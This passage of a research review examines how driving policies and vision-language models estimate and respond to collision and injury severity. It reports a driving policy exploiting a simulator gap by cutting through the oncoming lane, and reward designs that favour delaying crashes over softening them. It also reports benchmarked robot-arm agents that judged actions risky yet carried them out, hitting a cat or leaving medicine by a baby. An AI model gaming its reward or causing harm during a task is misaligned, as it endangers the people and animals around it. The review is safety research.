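| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Replacing full braking with the best constant braking prevented few collisions but cut the average harm by 71%, so counting only collisions would have missed most of the improvement.

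In a separate test of 5,000 scenarios, Wang and colleagues deliberately used a PPO policy from before training had settled. It collided in 75% of scenarios, compared with 85% for the formula, but its average harm per scenario was higher, at 12.2 against 9.9, so its crashes were about 40% more harmful on average. Combining this policy with the formula lowered the average harm to 7.4. However, the hybrid's safeguard relies on the same kind of vehicle model as the simulation, so it would be less dependable if the radio data or the assumed braking ability were wrong.

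Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, trained a policy for the same three-vehicle arrangement with a flat collision penalty of around 3,000 points. They counted any gap under 2 metres as a collision. In typical motorway scenarios, the policy succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 37% for a conventional emergency-braking rule. A flat penalty can therefore work well when there is room to avoid the crash. Once a crash is certain, though, the policy gains nothing directly from softening it, but does gain from postponing it, because later penalties count for less.

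### A policy derived from racing

In April 2026, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues trained a simulated car to overtake 15 others on a racetrack (*Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They reasoned that racing and emergency avoidance both require control at the limit of tyre grip. In a second version, the car drove against the traffic.

The reward does not grade severity and has no collision penalty. At each step the car earns 5*T*², where *T* is the throttle from 0 to 1, or loses 2 points if it flips the steering from one extreme to the other. A crash ends the episode, so the car loses only the reward it could have earned afterwards. At full throttle and with a γ of 0.99, that is up to 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500 points. *ReBound* (2026), a study of driving agents that continue after a crash, calls this effect a "hidden collision penalty".

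The reward lost in a crash does not depend directly on how hard the car hits or what it hits. If a crash is unavoidable, the policy even earns more reward by staying on the throttle until impact than by slowing down. The policy has no brake command and receives only 170 distance measurements across a 90-degree view, so it has no direct information about whether an obstacle is a person or a wall.

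The researchers tested both versions on a one-tenth-scale car at 1 m/s, with ten trials for each direction of approach. The version trained against traffic avoided 60% of head-on collisions, compared with 30% for the ordinary racing version and 10% for a conventional controller. In the side-on scenarios, both versions avoided just one more collision than the controller. The policy took 0.2 milliseconds per decision, and the controller took 13.2. These results are evidence that the policy is fast and perhaps that it is good at avoiding head-on collisions, but the researchers did not measure how severe the remaining collisions were.

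### What the policy has learned

Even a policy trained on injury may have learned only a simple habit, such as slowing down near anything that moves.

Huang and colleagues' results show that a policy can learn to avoid some collisions with little information about harm. In one experiment, they removed the penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no longer ended the episode after such collisions. Their policy still hit fewer of them during training than the earlier method did (476 against 608 on average), because the rest of its reward discouraged dangerous situations.

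Two policies trained with the same reward can behave differently. In one of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, the PPO policy accelerated briefly before braking hard, which kept it away from the vehicle behind. The SAC policy slowed down almost the whole time and kept farther from the vehicle in front. Neither policy's output explains its choice in terms of expected injury.

The critic, a second network that some algorithms use during training to predict future penalties, comes closest to estimating severity. With Porav and Newman's injury reward, its output approximates the expected number of deaths, with later deaths discounted. Engineers could record this number and compare it with simulated outcomes. But it combines the chance of a collision with its severity, so a likely minor crash and an unlikely fatal one can have the same value. In *How to Brake?*, the prediction would also include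 the penalties for short gaps and jerky braking.

A separate network could predict severity directly, but two recent safety predictors focus on whether a collision will happen. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses a network that classifies the coming moments as "collision" or "safe". *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) describes a finer-grained safety score and compares it with yes-or-no collision labels and, for paths without a collision, with measures such as how close the vehicles came.

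Some end-to-end driving models, which plan a path directly from camera images, learn about collision severity by imitating another policy. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" policy whose penalty for hitting another vehicle grows with impact speed. A larger model then learned to reproduce the teacher's paths from simulated images, without receiving the penalty. The larger model performed well on two driving benchmarks, but these do not measure injury, so we cannot tell from them how much of the teacher's caution about fast impacts it learned.

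### Simulated contact and rare crashes

A policy's estimate of harm can be no more accurate than the simulator's model of a collision. Rowe and colleagues' simulator represents vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists as plain boxes. Boxes are enough to calculate an impact speed, but not to distinguish a hit on a car's crush zone from a hit on its door, or to predict whether a pedestrian will go under the wheels. Boxes can also create false collisions. Sisask and colleagues found that CARLA's box around a light pole extends over the lane.

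Some simulations also leave out secondary impacts, such as a struck parked car hitting a bystander. Huang and colleagues' standard setup ends the episode at the first collision. Wang and colleagues use momentum and rebound to update the speeds after each collision, so a second crash adds to the total.

Policies can also exploit differences between the simulator and the real world. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, their policy drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane, where crossing carried no penalty. An error in a harm model could reward similarly dangerous behaviour, such as hitting objects whose danger the simulator underestimates.

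Real driving data cannot easily correct these errors because serious crashes are so rare. Rowe and colleagues describe many safety-critical interactions as "vanishingly rare" in recordings of human driving. A model that only imitates those recordings has almost no examples to learn from of someone choosing between two collisions.

Researchers can generate more crashes, but not necessarily severe ones. *CrashDojo* (2026) describes a simulator based on accident data that caused the tested car to crash in 59% of 300 runs. In the 29 runs where the vehicle meant to hit the tested car did so, the relative speed at first contact was only about 2.1 m/s (under 5 mph). *CCFM* (2026) sets a minimum closing speed for each type of collision. This produces severe crashes, but the designers then determine how common they are in training. If the policy cannot tell a severe emergency from a mild one in time,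 it will learn the best response to that artificial mix, which may be wrong on real roads.

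## How well vision-language models measure speed, size and distance

An injury risk curve takes speed in km/h, so a vision-language model (VLM) that estimates severity from video has to convert distances in pixels into metres. A single camera does not provide the scale for that conversion. A one-tenth scale model car 2 metres from the lens and moving at 1 m/s looks the same as the full-size car 20 metres away and moving at 10 m/s.

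This ambiguity does not affect timing. If an approaching car is 60 pixels wide in the image and widening by 30 pixels per second, it will arrive in about 60 / 30 = 2 seconds, whatever its true size. An agent could therefore predict the moment of contact correctly and still be unable to estimate how hard the impact would be.

### How one known length fixes the scale

One known size or speed is enough to fix the scale. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUANTIPHY*, give the example of a yellow car that is 5.67 m long and spans 135 pixels. Each pixel covers 5.67 / 135 = 0.042 m, so the car's width of 58 pixels comes to 2.44 m. If the car moved 300 pixels per second, its speed would be 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). With γ as the number of metres per pixel,

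real size = γ × size in pixels

real speed = γ × speed in pixels per second

and the same holds for acceleration. A known speed works equally well. If a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and crosses 35 pixels per second, γ is 0.04 m.

Any error in the known value carries over in full, so a car that is really 10% longer than assumed is also moving 10% faster than estimated. The scale also applies only at one distance from the camera, because each pixel covers twice as many metres on an object twice as far away.

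### The QuantiPhy benchmark

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, QuantiPhy, to test whether VLMs can calculate physical quantities from video. It has 3,355 questions about 569 videos, most of them 2 to 3 seconds long. The videos come from computer simulations, laboratory recordings and the internet. Each question states one size, speed or acceleration and asks for another quantity in real-world units. If objects move towards or away from the camera, the question also gives their distance.

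The score, called mean relative accuracy, is the share of ten error tolerances that an answer meets. The tolerances are 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%, and then 5%. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the model answers 42 km/h. The error is 16%, which is within the eight widest tolerances but not the last two, so the answer scores 0.8. (The paper's supplement lists narrower tolerances, from 50% to 5%, which would give 0.7.)

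An answer can score well and still be a poor basis for an injury estimate. The IIHS formula gives an average pedestrian hit by the car a 55% risk of serious injury at 50 km/h, but 37% at 42 km/h. With the wider tolerances, the score also penalises underestimates less than overestimates, although underestimating a speed is usually more dangerous. An answer of half the true speed scores 0.4, while double the true speed scores 0.

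GPT-5.1 had the highest average score of the 21 models, 53.1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.6, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 46.0. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion parameters scored 29.0 and 38.8.

People judging by eye scored 55.6 on questions about 18 of the videos. A program that located the objects precisely in each frame could score higher, because it could calculate most answers almost exactly.

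### Removing the video and changing the scale

To test how much the models relied on their inputs, Li and colleagues repeated 161 of the questions with changes. They first removed the video but left the text unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the video and multiplied the stated size or speed by a factor between 0.001 and 700, which changes the correct answer by the same factor. They also led the models through the calculation step by step.

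| Model | Normal | No video | False scale | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 23.1 |

Without the video, GPT-5.1, both Gemini models and Qwen3-VL-32B kept between 70% and 76% of their scores. Grok 4.1 kept 93%, and GPT-5 scored higher than it had with the video. Some quantities are easy to guess from the text alone. Given only the yellow car's length, GPT-5.1 was fairly close on the width but far off on the speed.

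The false scale lowered scores more. GPT-5.1 lost 73% of its score and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51%. (The paper's text describes drops of 70% to 80%, but most of these rows show smaller ones.) When the prompt gave the yellow car's length as 5,670 m, GPT-5.1 flagged this as implausible and switched from measuring pixels to working out the width from a car's usual proportions.

GPT-5.1 also defaulted to familiar values when the prompt was accurate but the scene was unusual. In one simulated video, a basketball accelerated at only about 1 m/s², but the model gave 9.8 m/s², the normal acceleration due to gravity.

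Step-by-step prompting helped only three of the 21 models. The models had to estimate the known object's size in pixels, then the scale, then the target's size or speed in pixels, and finally the answer in real units. Each answer went into the prompt for the next step, so early errors carried forward. If a model measured the yellow car as 150 pixels long instead of 135, and 52 pixels wide instead of 58, it would calculate a width of 1.97 m, which is 19% too small, although each measurement was off by only about 10%.

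### Is it wrong to reject a false scale?

Part of the drop in the false-scale probe may be reasonable, since a person would also doubt that a car is 5.67 km long. To address this objection, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, told eight models to trust the stated values even when these were unusual. They also multiplied every stated length, speed and distance by the same factor, so that the prompt stayed consistent with the video.

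The exponent *s* measures how strongly a model's answers follow the stated scale. If the scale changes by a factor α, the answer changes by α^s, so *s* is 1 for a model that uses the scale correctly and 0 for one that ignores it. The median *s* ranged from 0.69 for GLM-4.6V to 0.94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an *s* of 0.7, a tenfold increase in scale raises the answer only about fivefold. All eight models were most accurate at the objects' usual scale.

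Tan and colleagues ran a simpler test that avoids implausible values. They rewrote lengths in different units, such as 10 mm instead of 1 cm. The scene stays the same, so the answer should too. The two models they tested gave the same answer only 13% to 30% of the time, and 40% to 58% of the answers changed by more than a factor of two.

The models followed the stated scale least in ordinary internet footage (median *s* = 0.42) and almost fully in clips with the background removed (median *s* = 0.93). Road scenes are more like the internet footage because they contain familiar objects, which can prompt models to give typical answers.

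Training can reduce the problem. Tan and colleagues took a small model's own answers, multiplied them by the factor the change of scale required, and trained the model on the results. This raised its median *s* on QuantiPhy from 0.33 to 0.57 and its average accuracy across scales from 17.1 to 23.4. But at half the usual scale, accuracy fell by 5.3 points. A model can also follow the scale perfectly and still be wrong by the same factor every time.

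### What typical answers mean for a collision

Suppose cars on a street usually travel at 30 km/h, and one is about to hit a pedestrian at 60 km/h. The IIHS formula gives an average pedestrian a 75% risk of serious injury at that speed. A model that always estimates the typical speed would put the risk at 16%. It would give the same figure for a car travelling at 10 km/h, so its estimates would not show which car was more dangerous.

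Such a model might look accurate in a test of mostly ordinary traffic. Its largest underestimates would come in the fastest crashes, where an evasive action can prevent the most harm. Braking also increases errors in approach speed, as calculated earlier.

Mass is even harder to estimate, because it is often not visible. If a 1,500 kg car runs into a stationary 500 kg trailer at 15 m/s, the car's delta-v is 3.8 m/s. If the same trailer carries two tonnes of cargo, the car's delta-v is 9.4 m/s. With its doors closed, the trailer may look the same loaded or empty.

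QuantiPhy has no questions about mass or stiffness, but Tan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B could recognise changes that do not affect the outcome. For example, changing a sliding block's mass does not affect its stopping distance, and changing a ball's size does not affect its flight time. When the researchers asked by what factor the outcome would change, both models correctly answered that it would not on all 87 questions. For some of these changes, including those in mass, the researchers also asked for the outcome in metres before and after. The two answers should have matched, but they differed by more than about 10% in 95% of cases for Gemini and 77% for Qwen. The typical difference was about a factor of two.

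### Speed from a moving car

QuantiPhy is simpler than driving in several ways. The camera never moves, the target objects are rigid and do not rotate, and the scenes contain isolated movements instead of crashes. A car's camera moves with the car, so a model also has to separate the car's own motion from that of other vehicles.

In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) tested how well models judge speed in recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They asked ten open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters whether a marked vehicle was stopped, slow (up to 18 km/h) or faster. From camera images alone, the best model scored 43%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Giving the models five frames from the past two seconds instead of one did not consistently help, although a single frame contains almost no direct evidence of movement.

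The models' estimates of their own car's speed were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h on average. A difference of 10 km/h can raise a pedestrian's risk of serious injury from 33% to 55%. Winter and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the models' internal activations, and its estimates were off by 4.7 to 5.8 km/h on average. So the activations held more accurate information about speed than the models' answers did, although the formula had the advantage of training on 6,000 labelled examples.

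A car can measure its own speed from its wheels, so estimating the other vehicle's speed matters more. But the models' internal activations contained little information specific to the marked vehicle. Further training raised one model's score for classifying the car's own speed from 41% to 90%, but numerical estimates of other vehicles' speeds remained weak.

Answers about the car's speed improved greatly when the prompt stated the correct speed, but became much worse when it stated a false one. In QuantiPhy, models often rejected absurd values, whereas here they accepted plausible false ones without checking them against the images. A faulty speed reading could therefore enter a severity estimate uncorrected.

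### Driving questions answered without images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, January 2025) already showed signs that models rely on typical answers. It introduced DriveBench, which gave 12 models driving questions with clear images, images damaged in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and completely black images.

On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with clear images and 59.5% with black ones. Guessing would give about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with clear images. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without a usable image. By contrast, the largest Qwen2-VL's multiple-choice score fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without clear images.

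The text of the questions gave clues, such as which camera had recorded an object and where it appeared in the frame. Guessing the most common answer also helped, since "going straight" was correct for 78.6% of questions about the car's next movement in the dataset behind DriveBench. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers better in DriveBench itself, but one model still answered "going ahead" under every kind of image damage.

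When the images were damaged, people's score on questions about the car's own behaviour fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o's score may have stayed stable because the model makes little use of the image, rather than because it is robust to damaged images.

Later work found the same weakness in newer models. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) tests driving models with damaged images and degraded sensors. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on visual benchmarks without images. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three recent open-weight models scored almost the same without images on some 3D tasks but lost up to 60 percentage points on others. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, got every answer right without images on a multiple-choice volume test with a fixed layout.

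Models that output movements seem to depend more on the camera. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a simulated case in which a driving model slowed for a stationary car when it had full vision and drove on when it had none. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that such models' paths depended on the images and the car's recent motion, and hardly changed when researchers inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking or hard acceleration. The speed stated in a model's written reasoning might therefore have little effect on its driving, whether that speed is right or wrong.

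However, a good driving score does not prove that a model uses the camera. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) points out that when a simulator rewards progress and penalises collisions, a policy that always slows down can come close to the best possible score without using any visual input.

### Newer models and measuring tools

The models in QuantiPhy's original results date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 62.4 on 158 of the benchmark's questions when *SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in November 2026. People scored 55.6 in the original study, though on a different set of questions. *SceneRuler* did not repeat the tests that removed the video or gave a false scale, so the improvement could come from better measurement, better guesses or both.

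Their own system separates measurement from language. A VLM, GPT-6.1 Sol, identifies the relevant objects and describes how each one moves, for example by rolling or falling freely. A program then builds a simple 3D scene and adjusts its sizes, positions and speeds until the scene matches the video and obeys the laws of motion. The scale comes from the known value in the question and sometimes also from gravity. A falling object gains 9.8 m/s every second, so the distance it falls in metres can be calculated from the time it takes. Finally, the VLM compares the reconstruction with the video and gives an answer.

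This system scored 70.9 and answered every question, while Gemini's 11 missing answers counted as zero. Gemini averaged about 67 on the questions it did answer, so the missing answers account for roughly half of the gap between the two. He and colleagues did not test GPT-6.1 Sol without the reconstruction, so it is unclear how much of the rest comes from the method and how much from the model.

A clearer benefit is that the system can report when the video does not contain enough information to answer a question. It classified the requested quantity as measurable in 47 of the 158 questions, and scored 78.1 on those and 67.9 on the rest. When the system reports that a speed cannot be measured, a planner could allow for a wider range of speeds.

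Measuring tools can also introduce errors. In one video, the system mistook a ruler's half-centimetre marks for centimetre marks, so every length was wrong by the same factor. In two other cases, the reconstruction gave a nearly correct value, but the VLM replaced it with a worse one. He et al. also found four questions where the benchmark's answer looked wrong, including one that listed a height of 10 m for an opening about as tall as a 21 cm ball.

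Estimating depth from the video did not solve the scale problem. PhysMind, an earlier system that took its scale from estimated depth instead of the known value, scored 42.3 in the same comparison. It produced a measurement for only 90 of the questions and used a VLM's direct answer for the rest. This is not evidence against real depth sensors, such as the depth cameras Li and colleagues used to establish the correct answers for their laboratory videos.

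Specialised tools can measure vehicle speed well from ordinary footage. *Calibration-Free Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2026) uses the known positions of points on a vehicle's body to set the scale. Its median error was −0.9%, and 87.6% of its estimates were within 20% of the true speed. Larger errors in the rest raised the mean absolute error to 20.8%. In *ForeSpeed* (2025), forensic software measured speeds from security cameras with an average error of −0.96 mph. This indicates little bias, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. A person also had to select the stretch of road for each measurement.

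The reconstruction by He and colleagues took a median of 21 minutes per question and requires a fixed camera, so it could help to analyse a crash afterwards but not to avoid one. A car that has to act within a second needs sensors that measure distance or closing speed directly, such as lidar or radar, although neither can detect whether a trailer ahead is empty.

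## Whether general-purpose models judge injury severity and act on it

A model that cannot measure speed may still recognise a serious injury from a description that includes the relevant facts, such as a three-year-old with one of their grandmother's pills in their mouth. Researchers have asked models to grade severity from written scenes, crash records and road images. When models control or direct a robot, researchers have mostly tested whether they recognise a hazard and respond safely, not whether they can judge how bad the injury would be.

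### Written scenes from hospital reports

The hospital-report benchmark introduced earlier is ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in September 2025. A language model turned 2023 reports from about 100 US hospitals into short scenes and added an action that a robot or assistant might take. Five raters answered the same questions as the models about the type of injury, its severity, the effect of the action and the severity afterwards. The raters' consensus serves as the correct answer, so it reflects what people expect to happen in the scene rather than the original patient's outcome. The severity grades do not correspond to AIS scores. The raters graded 139 of the 319 scenes as severe, 142 as moderate, 32 as minor and 6 as harmless. The researchers had removed scenes that were too ambiguous for the raters to agree on, so the test is probably easier than judging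 real emergencies.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on identifying the type of injury and 88.7% on recognising high severity. The benchmark's list of metrics suggests the second figure is recall, the share of severe scenes that a model grades as severe. If so, the models missed about 16 of the 139 severe scenes on average. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that called every scene severe would score 100% despite being right about only 44% of them.

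The models did worse on the questions about actions. The best scores were 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on severity afterwards. Always choosing the most common answer would score 38% and 34%, so the models were not just guessing. But choosing an evasive action requires comparing what would happen after each option. Even the best model got about a third of those severity grades wrong, so a model could recognise a danger reliably and still choose a poor evasive action.

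Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, were less accurate. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 on the type of injury and 19% lower on high severity. GPT-5 nano scored 5% and 17% lower. In a separate test of whether models respected a robot's physical limits, longer reasoning helped small models catch up with larger ones, but it takes more time, which reduces a small model's speed advantage.

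### Injuries on video

The video part of ASIMOV-2.0 has 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds, generated by Google's Veo 3. Only 94 show a realistic injury, and the raters graded about 39 of those as severe, so the clips provide much less evidence about severity than the written scenes do.

All the model families recognised risks less accurately from video than from text. The gap was 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the models had seen very different amounts of video in training. Gemini may also have had an advantage because Google's models created the scenes and clips.

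When asked for the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the raters' answer in 56% of the clips. The raters' answers for a single clip could have a standard deviation of almost a second, so some of this error may come from the raters' times used as the reference.

Even so, acting 0.75 seconds too late would leave almost no room to brake in the earlier pedestrian example. Acting too early usually does less harm, and Gemini placed the moment before the raters' average more often than GPT-5 did. The models were also asked about an injury in hindsight, whereas a robot would have to recognise the moment as it happened.

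Few scores newer than the 2025 results are available. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that Google's robotics models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written scenarios based on injury reports and by 10% on video. Blockchain News' *Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Safety Breakthrough* attributes the video figure to a Google DeepMind post of 14 April 2026. Both figures are relative to Gemini 3.0 Flash, so they do not show how much the field has improved since the 2025 results.

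A newer version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In one demonstration, the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and had it resume work once the area was clear. Detecting people helps avoid collisions, but it does not require estimating injury.

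### Grading crashes from records

Crash records provide real outcomes instead of raters' expectations. In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted 58,903 records from Washington State and Illinois into text. They used it to train TrafficSafe, a system based on the open-weight language model Llama 3.1, to assign each crash one of five grades, from no apparent injury to fatal.

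The main measure in this research is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are right, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The smaller TrafficSafe model scored 0.63 on severity in Washington and 0.57 in Illinois, compared with 0.55 and 0.40 for the best conventional machine-learning methods. A model nearly nine times as large did slightly better in Washington but slightly worse in Illinois. The smaller Illinois model scored about 0.49 in both North Carolina and Maine without further training.

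Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*, applied the method to a database of 624,392 crashes. They trained and tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on three samples: one random, one with about the same number of crashes from each county, and one with equal numbers from each severity grade. The table gives the results on crashes held back from training:

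| Sample | Accuracy | F1, serious injury | F1, fatal | Fatal crashes in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.4% | 36.4% | 17.4% | 10 |
| Balanced by county | 79.1% | 46.9% | 26.7% | 22 |
| Balanced by severity | 58.0% | 46.4% | 65.9% | 493 |

No one had an apparent injury in 78.8% of the test crashes, so a program that always predicted no apparent injury would nearly match the random sample's 81.4% accuracy while missing every serious or fatal crash.

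The test balanced by severity has the opposite problem, because 20% of its crashes are fatal, compared with 0.53% in the full database. If the model finds 66% of fatal crashes and wrongly calls 8.5% of the others fatal, which would fit its F1 score, only about 4% of the crashes it called fatal in the full database would be fatal. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the false alarms are likely to come from serious-injury crashes, which are also rare. Saroj and colleagues warn against ranking the three results, since each comes from a different set of crashes.

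### When the record reveals the outcome

Saroj and colleagues also warn that crash records may contain information that directly or indirectly reveals the injury. A model that uses this information is classifying past crashes rather than predicting future ones, so they recommend checking the inputs for it before using such a model for early prediction.

TrafficSafe's inputs include whether an airbag deployed, which is unknown until the crash happens. They also include the driver's blood alcohol level, which a car about to hit another vehicle cannot measure in the other driver. By the researchers' measure, blood alcohol had about a quarter of the total influence on the model's predictions of serious and fatal crashes.

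The alcohol record might also reveal the outcome. A positive result made a severe prediction much more likely, even when the driver was below the legal limit. Drivers who tested at zero and those with no test shared one category, which had almost no effect. If police test drivers more often after bad crashes, a positive result would itself be a clue to severity. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the danger of drinking, which is certainly part of it, but their analysis does not separate the two explanations.

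These models are therefore useful for studying which recorded circumstances accompany severe crashes. To help choose an evasive action, a model would need to use information available to the car before the collision, such as the types of vehicle and their predicted speeds and angle of impact. It would also have to compare the likely injuries from braking and steering in the same emergency, but a crash record contains the outcome of only one of them.

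### Severity in road images

In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested severity judgements made before any crash. They labelled 500 images of roads in Bangladesh, which pedestrians, rickshaws, buses and motorcycles often share. For each image, three small open-weight models had to identify the main hazard, classify the danger as immediate or one that might develop later, grade its severity as low, medium or high, and recommend a defensive action.

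| Model | Severity accuracy | High-severity cases found (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 49.8% | 13 |

The most accurate model found none of the high-severity cases, because it graded most scenes as medium. In one image, a vulnerable pedestrian was in immediate danger, but the models focused on a more conspicuous rickshaw and graded the severity as medium. A planner could not use such a model to identify the cases where a better choice would prevent the most harm.

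The labels are also uncertain. One undergraduate labelled each image and two members of the team reviewed it, but nobody measured how often independent raters would agree. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so the right grade may depend on information that neither the model nor the labeller had. The results cover only small models, and larger ones may do better.

MiniCPM-V-4.6 overrated the danger in other ways, giving the high grade too often and classifying every scene as containing an immediate risk, although the labels put only 41 of the 500 in that category. All three models also reported a hazard in a scene that the researchers had labelled as having none. None of the models did noticeably better at detecting hazards than a model that always answered yes, which would have been correct for the 89% of images that contained one.

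Image quality can lead a model to make either kind of error. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. An image counted as hazardous if it matched phrases such as "a cyclist in the lane" better than phrases describing a clear road. Richards then degraded 2,000 road images and recorded how often the classification changed.

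Motion blur changed 20.1% of verdicts from hazardous to safe and 4.2% from safe to hazardous. Covering part of the image changed 2.5% from hazardous to safe and 15.3% from safe to hazardous. A driver with a blocked view would also have reason to slow down, so some of these hazardous verdicts might lead to sensible behaviour. But CLIP's score measures only whether a scene resembles a hazard, so a higher score does not mean someone would be hurt more badly. Richards also cites a 2025 paper by Choi, Lee and Song on vision-language models overreacting to images that resemble emergencies.

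### Recognising a hazard and causing it anyway

A correct judgement helps only if the model acts on it. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Look Before You Jump In* by giving VLMs control of a simulated robot arm in a household. Their benchmark, LBJ-Bench, contains 91 scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm and 12 in which it would not.

In one scene, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. When asked, GPT-6 Astra said this would be risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but closed the door and hit the cat.

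The researchers tested every model on both judging risk and acting, using the same images and instructions. To judge risk, the model only had to answer yes or no. To act, it chose movements step by step and could refuse at any point, while the simulator recorded whether the harmful situation occurred. The instructions were reworded versions of simple requests, some vaguer and some with an everyday reason added. The rewording had little effect, with harm rates for all models combined ranging from 34.9% to 40.5% across versions, compared with 37.5% for the original wording.

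| Model | Judged risky | Refused as unsafe | Failed | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 35.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
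| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 0.4% | 92.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |

Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. A model's risk judgements are a poor predictor of how it will act. GPT-6 Luna recognised more of the risks than Gemini 4 Argon but caused harm more than twice as often.

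The three models at the bottom of the table caused little harm mainly because they could not do the tasks. More skilled models cause more harm when they fail to refuse. Claude Fable 5.2 was good at carrying out instructions, so it caused harm in about 94% of the episodes that it did not refuse as unsafe.

The gap between judging and acting may partly result from the test's design. Asking whether an action is risky draws attention to danger in a way that an instruction to close a door does not. The models were also asked about risk only for hazardous instructions, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. A fairer comparison would also ask about risk in the harmless scenes.

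Chang and colleagues also set the models' reasoning effort to low where possible, so the results may understate what the models can do with more time. In a separate comparison, asking for a short written explanation before each action made almost no difference. The harm rate was 41.0% with the explanation and 39.5% without it. That is weak evidence about the models' full reasoning modes, which can work through a problem at much greater length. However, a low setting is a realistic choice for a robot that has to react quickly.

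### Why the agents caused harm

Chang and colleagues used another model to classify the agents' written reasoning in 1,224 harmful episodes. In 48.7% of them, the agent never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. In 26.2%, it mentioned one of them without identifying any danger, for example by using a baby as a landmark for where to put something. In 16.3%, it identified a danger but went ahead, and in 8.7% it misread the scene, for example by mistaking a lit stove for one that was off.

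In 67.6% of its harmful episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 identified a danger and tried to work around it. For example, when told to put medicine next to a baby, it recognised that the baby could get hurt and kept the arm from touching the baby, but it left the medicine within reach.

Reminding the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised their average refusal rate from 27.3% to 36.6% and lowered their harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. This suggests that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. Even with the reminder, they caused harm in almost a third of episodes.

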